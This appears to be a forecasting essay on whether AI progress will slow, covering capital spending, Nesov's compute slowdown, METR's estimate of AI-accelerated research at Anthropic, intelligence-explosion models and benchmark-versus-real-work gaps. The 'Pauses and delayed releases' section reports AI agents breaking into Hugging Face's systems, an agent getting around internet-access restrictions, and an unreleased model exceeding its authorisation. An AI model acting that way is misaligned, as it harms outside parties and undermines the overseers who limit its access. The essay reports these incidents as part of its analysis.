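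For the best models, the 60-fold estimate is almost certainly too high because they have no stronger model to imitate. The threefold estimate may be too low because it omits the gains from reasoning.

The next table shows how much the ECI's growth, now 14 points a year, would slow if spending stayed flat, again assuming that the score depends only on the logarithm of effective compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute now | Growth with flat spending | ECI points a year with flat spending |
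|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 4.3-fold | 7.5 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 14-fold | 9.5 |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 86-fold | 10.9 |

If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the end of spending growth slows progress by less than a quarter instead of almost half. This unresolved difference explains why people who agree about budgets can still disagree about progress in the 2030s.

The table treats the inputs as independent, which they are not. Sparsity is an example. By Nesov's reckoning, a network that uses one part in eight at a time does as well as an ordinary one with three times the compute, and a network that uses one part in 30 does as well as one with six times the compute. But the text needed per active parameter rises threefold and sixfold too, so part of the gain disappears once text is scarce. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 essay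 guesses, with low confidence, that if companies froze their compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would fall to half its pace in two or three years. (AI systems that do research could change this.)

### Spending carried forward to 2029

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and, after their first-quarter results, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In October they still expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, as Charles Fitzgerald shows in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

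The table is based on the 77% rise repeating every year. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output, so the third column uses a constant world output of $110 trillion. The last two columns start from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which was running at $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

| Year | Investment by the four companies | Share of world output | Revenue if it triples yearly | Revenue if it doubles yearly |
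|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 0.7% | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.2% | $315 billion | $210 billion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 2.1% | $945 billion | $420 billion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 3.7% | $2.8 trillion | $840 billion |

Four trillion dollars is about an eighth of the United States' yearly output. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 105 gigawatts of data centres in one year, which is more than a fifth of the country's average power use. Four more years of growth at this rate would bring yearly spending to about $39 trillion, more than the whole world now invests in a year. The trend therefore has to end by the early 2030s unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

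Investment is now about seven times the two AI companies' revenue. The amounts don't have to match in any one year, since chips last several years and the four companies also build for search, advertising and other cloud customers. If revenue triples every year, the ratio falls to 1.4 by 2029 and the spending starts to look affordable, but if revenue only doubles every year, the ratio is still almost five.

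Forecasters expect spending to grow by less than 77% in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects investment by nine cloud companies, including Chinese ones, to rise 60% to more than $1.5 trillion, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports. The American software company Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, according to udn's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

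The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current income. Investment by the five largest American cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations is growing about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. If investment and operating cash were equal in late 2026 and kept growing at these rates, investment would be 2.6 times operating cash by late 2029. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Investors responded by cutting the market value of the four biggest spenders by about $900 billion in one day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

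Lenders have been more willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, and its payments will repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise.

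Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2026 and 2027. But Broadcom or Google supported about nine-tenths of the debt, so the deals mostly show that investors trust those two companies, which can't guarantee trillions of dollars of debt.

### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov worked out in 2025 what would happen if the money stopped growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The site it planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. By his count the computing power of the largest training system was growing 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Over six years, from 2022 to 2028, this gives

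3.55^6 = 2,000

Most of that growth comes from rising budgets. The cost of the largest system went from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion for Abilene. At the same rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought companies could not pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. With a constant budget, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take

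log(2,000) / log(1.4) = 22.6 years

and would arrive around 2050. Since gains depend on the logarithm of compute, the part of progress that comes from compute would continue at a little over a quarter of its former pace.

This account predicts that progress will slow around 2028 or 2029 but not stop. On the ECI, this would look like a straight line followed by a flatter one. The slowdown might show up later. One commenter expects that if compute growth slows by 2029, progress will look clearly slower only in 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the compute they have.

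Other readers think Nesov's pace after the bend is too low. When demand stops outrunning supply, Nvidia would have to give up much of its profit margin, causing a one-time drop in chip prices. One reader expects chip production to grow 1.3-fold and chips to improve 1.2-fold each year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. That would still be a sharp slowdown, but it would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by about five years, to 2045.

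Budgets have grown enough since then that the first half of Nesov's forecast now looks likely to hold. A $140 billion training system would cost less than a fifth of what the four largest investors are spending in 2026. His newer estimates show a more gradual slowdown. He expects the compute for the first stage of training to grow 3.9-fold a year from 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, then 2.2-fold a year to 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. After allowing for scarce text, he thinks the improvement from 2028 to 2031 will be about two-thirds as large as the one from 2026 to 2028. It would also take three years instead of two, so the yearly pace of improvement would fall by more than half.

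### Revenue as a source of further growth

The best reason to expect no slowdown in 2028 is that customers may pay for the next stage of growth. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better models. Nesov predicts a slowdown only if AI falls short of transformative success. The disagreement is about whether revenue will grow enough, and so far it has grown far faster than most observers in 2025 expected.

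You and Bye also calculate that if revenue from the best AI models keeps tripling every year, it will match the present size of the world economy in about six years. By then, the loop must either have broken or have changed the world. They don't consider continued tripling a reasonable forecast. They suggest that the jump in 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful, as chatbots did in 2023, and that growth will slow unless AI reaches another such threshold.

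Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed from its peak. Revenue rose 147% in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year, so one slower quarter is weak evidence of saturation. Whether growth will continue is the biggest open question about the company, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), because Anthropic has already promised to buy compute on the assumption that it will. These commitments total $895.4 billion, according to an amended share prospectus cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

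Such contracts make growth through 2028 more likely, because companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centers. They also make a sudden stop after that more likely, because a company that has bought more compute than its customers need will not order several times as much again.

### Pauses and delayed releases

Companies can also choose to slow progress. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that the company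 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do.

None of these decisions shows that the next improvement was hard to reach. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld it because of how it behaved. But for a while, a chart of public releases would look the same as if training had stopped producing better models.

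Later scores should make it possible to distinguish a pause from a shortage of money or ideas. If companies run out of money or ideas, the curve stays flatter. After a pause, the curve should return to its old slope, shifted later, and perhaps catch up, because chips keep arriving and research on algorithms continues during the pause. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-week pause sets progress back by about half a point, which is far too small to see in the scores, and a three-month delay sets it back by 3.5 points.

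The pauses have not visibly slowed progress so far. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared the top of the ECI with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, and the index was still rising 14 points a year. A longer pause, agreed on by several companies or imposed by governments, could slow progress for years. It would also cut the revenue that pays for new data centres, so growth might take longer to resume than it took to stop.

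## Whether AI research done by AI offsets rising costs

If companies stopped raising their budgets, the ECI would rise by about 7.5 points a year instead of 14, assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Under that assumption, better algorithms account for 5.7 of the 14 points. They would have to account for 12.2 to make up for the lost 6.5, so research on algorithms would have to progress slightly more than twice as fast as it does now.

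AI systems already do part of the research that improves language models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. If this speedup lasts, it is enough to make up for flat budgets. Whether it lasts depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and published estimates of that rate fall on both sides of the threshold above which the speedup would fade.

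### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed number of chips can do with it, and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard formula in the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and at λ = 0.5 it brings only 41% more. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1 and λ = 1, doubling the quality of the software doubles the effort needed to improve it by another 1%. Some gains, such as those from removing duplicated text from the training data, are available only once.

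As long as people do the research, companies keep up the pace by hiring. For growth to be steady, the rise in R^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), which means

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

The returns parameter r is the ratio of the two exponents:

r = λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

The parameter r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and the staff of the leading companies 2.36-fold, so r is log(2.51)/log(2.36), or 1.07.

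Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to A. Leaving out constants, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β) = A^(β(r − 1))

If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as the software improves, but if r is above 1, growth speeds up. The table shows three cases, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

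| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 186 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |

In every row, the number of AI researchers doubles each time the software does. In the top row, the difficulty quadruples with each doubling of the software, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last, as in Naam's square law. In the bottom row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and the formula gives infinitely good software after 20 months, though one of its assumptions would fail before then.

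If the ECI follows the logarithm of effective compute, the middle row corresponds to a straight line on the ECI, the top row to a curve that keeps rising but flattens, and the bottom row to a curve that bends upward. Once AI does the research and budgets are flat, r would determine which of these paths progress follows.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) called the bottom row a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips. They judged that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli collects the published estimates.

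| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields together (Eth and Davidson) | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central values are slightly above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Even a small error can reverse the forecast, for example if r is estimated at 1.1 but is actually 0.9.

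### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A simple way to include this is to make research effort depend equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

R = √(labour × experiments)

With a fixed number of chips, labour still grows in proportion to A, but the experiments do not. R then grows only as √A, which has the same effect as halving r, so progress speeds up only if r is above 2. The steady case in the table (r = 1) slows down like the top row, and the accelerating case (r = 2) becomes steady. None of the central estimates above reaches 2.

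Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If compute per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the number of experiments rises with A too, and the threshold returns to 1. If it falls only half as fast (as 1/√A), R grows as A^0.75 and the threshold is 1.33. It is unclear how far compute per experiment can fall, since a small test may miss improvements that help mainly in big training runs.

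The square-root formula also implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments are strict complements, like drivers and lorries, another million AI researchers add nothing once every chip is in use. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from strict complements to fairly easy substitution.

The estimates of r have a related problem. They divide the growth of software by the growth in the number of researchers, but compute for experiments was growing too. If that compute tripled every year, then by the square-root formula research effort grew 2.66-fold a year instead of 2.36-fold, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.94 even before the halving.

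Training time also limits how fast AI can improve itself. If a new model takes three months to train, each round of improvement takes at least three months, however many AI researchers there are. Eth and Davidson think more efficient algorithms could shorten the training runs, but a company would then have to give up some of the gain in quality.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI now speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

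The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Mowshowitz quotes this list at length, along with METR's main findings.

Scores on the AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that progress has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

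Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The next table compares these factors with the loss of 6.5 ECI points a year that flat budgets would cause. It applies each factor to a developer that would otherwise improve by 14 points a year.

| Analysis | Factor | Extra points a year | Enough to replace 6.5 points? |
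|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.4 | no |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 5.6 | almost |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 12.6 | yes |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 26.6 | yes |

The break-even factor is 1.46. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the loss from flat budgets is only 4.5 points, and the break-even factor falls to 1.32. But the table overstates how easily AI research could offset flat budgets, because AI researchers need chips too. A company that stopped buying more compute would have less for running agents and testing their ideas than it now plans to have, so part of the speed-up would probably disappear.

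METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic without AI would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. The people METR interviewed said that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

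METR also looked at whether limits on better algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data might stop progress within the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR says it is not confident in its current one.

### The redacted evidence

Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep rival developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions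 matched his own.

The reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that work would help competitors. But without published support, the 80% figure remains an expert guess. Even the people who saw the evidence did not all agree. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani report disagreements within the team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

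Anthropic's descriptions of its own numbers in August are a reason for caution about company figures in general. In its public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the overall factor plausibly did exceed 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

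The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether a company is above or below 2.

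### Other explanations for the speed-up

Catching up could explain part of the acceleration, because a company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work, which is easier than discovering them. It may also explain part of the acceleration seen with Mythos Preview, since the public ECI is still rising at its old pace.

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is not real. If the early growth rate were 36% higher, the factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 with no change in the recent scores. A German translation of the report's opening, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), lists the unusually slow growth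 from 2023 to 2025 among METR's reasons for thinking it might have overestimated the acceleration.

The same list includes reasons the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the public ECI can't include models that nobody outside the company has tested. If they are as good as the internal scores suggest, the public index should start to rise faster when Anthropic releases them or their successors.

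More staff, more compute for experiments or better training data could also explain part of the change, even with faster growth in training compute ruled out. METR had figures on several of these and still attributed most of the change to AI, but it did not publish a breakdown of the rest.

In METR's NanoGPT experiment, even the best agent was worth its cost only up to a budget of $3,300, which suggests that AI agents doing research reach diminishing returns early. The test was hard because people had already made most of the easy improvements, but AI research as a whole will be in a similar position after a few years of faster progress. The result doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, where people and AI work together on many problems that still have easy gains left.

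### How productive the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

Progress comes from training compute and from software. If compute grows at its past rate, software has to supply all of the increase needed for total progress to go twice as fast. Software would have to improve three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of the progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for this software speedup to allow for uncertainty.

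Software research needs both labour and experiments. Under the square-root formula, with the usual growth in compute for experiments, making research 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra tentatively estimates that this speedup would today take about 10 times the labour. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would not achieve that, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

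Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. A few months earlier, they had said about six times with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate.

It is weak confirmation, though, because the figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without help. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the doubling. If progress is really 1.4 times as fast and software used to supply half of it, software progress must now be 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about 3 times the labour. The employees would then be overestimating their productivity fourfold.

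Code output gives a rough lower bound on how much AI increases research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who helped introduce the time horizon, calculates that this implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

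In the simple model without experiments, even a one-off tenfold gain in productivity speeds up progress only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find and growth returns to its old rate. The software ends up about 2.7 years ahead of where it would have been, which is how long it would take to multiply the staff by ten if it grew 2.36-fold a year. To keep software progress at twice the old rate, effective labour has to grow 5.6-fold (2.36 × 2.36) every year. Hiring supplies one factor of 2.36, so AI has to make each researcher 2.36 times as productive every year as the year before.

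If the self-reports are roughly right, a rise from 6 to 12 in a few months is well above that requirement for now. But it doesn't show whether r is above 1, because AI's help started from almost nothing, and its growth would speed up research for a while under any value of r. The value of r matters once AI does nearly all the work and further growth in research effort has to come from the software itself. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, which the past year's data can't show.

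### Cheaper work and new abilities

In the simple model, all research effort is interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students could then match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The October 2026 paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform.

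Efficiency alone runs into the tasks that only people can do. If AI performs a share α of the tasks at no cost, the L human researchers can all move to the rest, and total research effort is at most

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the economy.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Most that research effort can grow, σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 |
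|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |

Capability alone fails for a different reason. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 more. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company still has the equivalent of only 200 researchers, because the same chips must cover more kinds of work. That total grows only if the AI becomes more efficient.

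A self-sustaining acceleration thus requires two returns parameters to be above 1. For efficiency this is the r of 1.07 from before. For capability the formula is

r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon (1.93 a year in natural logarithms, or a doubling every 131 days), s = 0.46 is the part of that growth due to better algorithms, and g_R = 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. The number k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work people still have to do. The result is about 3.5, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.2.

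Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both parameters above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, as Tadepalli stresses. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and for training, and including either would make an explosion less likely. Efficiency is the lower of the two parameters in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result.

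The capability estimate is probably less secure than that result suggests. The value of k comes from 96 METR tasks that people have been timed completing, and very few of those take longer than a working day, whereas real research projects last months. If long tasks make up more of AI research than of METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon automates less. With the lowest k in Tadepalli's range, 0.52, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and r_C falls to about 1.4. If tasks also can't replace one another at all, r_C falls to 0.54. The calculation also relies on the finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow equally fast, but they did not between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

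Under Tadepalli's definitions, doing an old task more cheaply never counts as a new ability. Doing it better doesn't either, because the definitions treat a very good result and a cheap adequate one as equivalent. This is too strict, because developers can turn more efficient training into new abilities by training a larger model on the same budget, as Eth and Davidson point out. Cheaper inference also lets developers use longer chains of thought and more attempts, but this improves results slowly. AlphaCode needed a thousand times as many attempts to go from solving 15% of its programming problems to solving 30%. If running costs fall 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait seven and a half years to run a thousand times as many attempts.

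The pace of efficiency gains is also the least certain number in the model. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency gains leads to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Tadepalli's main estimate of this pace comes from the prices of openly available models on one set of science questions. Anthropic showed METR its internal figures on inference efficiency, so AI companies probably have much better data.

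## Whether benchmark trends hold on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents finish tasks set by the companies' own researchers, and the rates are far lower than benchmark trends suggest. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) uses these figures to estimate an 80% time horizon on real work of about 9 minutes for Google and, after some adjustments, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Benchmarks imply horizons of roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

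Naam estimated those longer horizons from ECI scores, using his rule of thumb of five points per doubling; METR did not measure them. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of that older but measured value.

Naam concludes that agents are much less capable on real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing because they improve more slowly on real work. The evidence that they are less capable is strong, but the evidence that they improve more slowly covers only a few months and depends on how reliable the agents have to be.

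### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers January to July. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The tasks are real requests, but the human times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

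On 18 November, an update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, extended the series to October. It gives these success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that they successfully answered 72% of technical questions but completed only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. The lowest rate, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models.

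Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it is evidence about the level of real-world performance but not about how fast that performance is rising.

### A delay or a different curve

A lower level doesn't have to change the shape of the curve. Suppose that the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon always stays 33 times shorter. Real work then reaches today's benchmark horizon after

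log₂(33) × 4 months = 5.04 × 4 months = 20 months

Google's 41-fold gap would mean a delay of 21 months, so a benchmark forecast for the end of 2028 would come true on real work in the summer of 2030. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold difference is only 7 doublings.

A widening gap has much larger consequences. The next table starts from Naam's figures for OpenAI and compares three invented paths for real work.

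| Months from now | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 8 months | Real work, adding 16 minutes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 hours | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 70 hours | 2.1 hours | 45 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 24 | 560 hours | 17 hours | 2.1 hours | 48 minutes |
| 36 | 4,500 hours | 137 hours | 6 hours | 64 minutes |
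| Gap after 36 months | | 33-fold | 750-fold | 4,200-fold |

The gap between benchmarks and real work widens in both of the last two columns, but progress on real work is linear only in the last. Performance on real work could fall further behind benchmarks and still improve exponentially. The gap would also widen if progress on real work kept its old pace while benchmark progress sped up, as it has at Anthropic.

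Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. At the benchmark pace, the horizon would double only once in those four months, so showing that growth was slower requires data precise enough to distinguish a doubling from an increase of, say, a third.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. The length of the tasks they complete about a quarter to a third of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend.

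To estimate the horizon at higher success rates, one can fit METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints).

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

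By this rough calculation, real work kept close to the benchmark pace at 50% but fell far behind it at 80%. The 80% result is much less secure, because it extends a line through tasks of several hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. The 50% horizon would hardly move. An AI classifier could easily be wrong by two percentage points. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since this fit includes none of his adjustments.)

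On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run. The 80% horizon rose from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, so it doubled about every five months. Over the same three years, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, dismisses most of what people infer from METR's chart but agrees that models improve at a similar rate on both measures. METR called the two trends very similar in its May 2026 risk report, according to Metavert.

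Over shorter periods the two can diverge, as they did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and seem to have done at OpenAI. The next strong model, Mythos Preview, raised the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 4 hours. A few months of slow progress at 80% are therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, including on real work.

Another reason not to read much into horizons of 9 and 16 minutes is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. If the same is true of tasks at Google and OpenAI, a small gain in ability or a small measurement error could lift an 80% horizon from 10 minutes to half an hour.

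### Timing, unclear requests and changing tasks

Part of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time is measured. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam notes that an expert in the field could often do the same task much faster, up to 10 times as fast. A hired programmer might need five hours to understand an unfamiliar training system and repair a fault that its maintainer could repair in half an hour. If a model can only just make that repair, its horizon is five hours when measured by the programmer's time and half an hour when measured by the maintainer's.

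If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of someone who already knows the system, up to a factor of 10 in the gap comes from whose time is measured. Removing the full factor of 10 would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold, or a delay of seven months. Naam is right that a factor of 10 can't account for the whole gap. It also can't explain a widening gap, unless the advantage of knowing the system grows with the length of the task. It might, since a newcomer to a large project may have to learn a great deal before starting.

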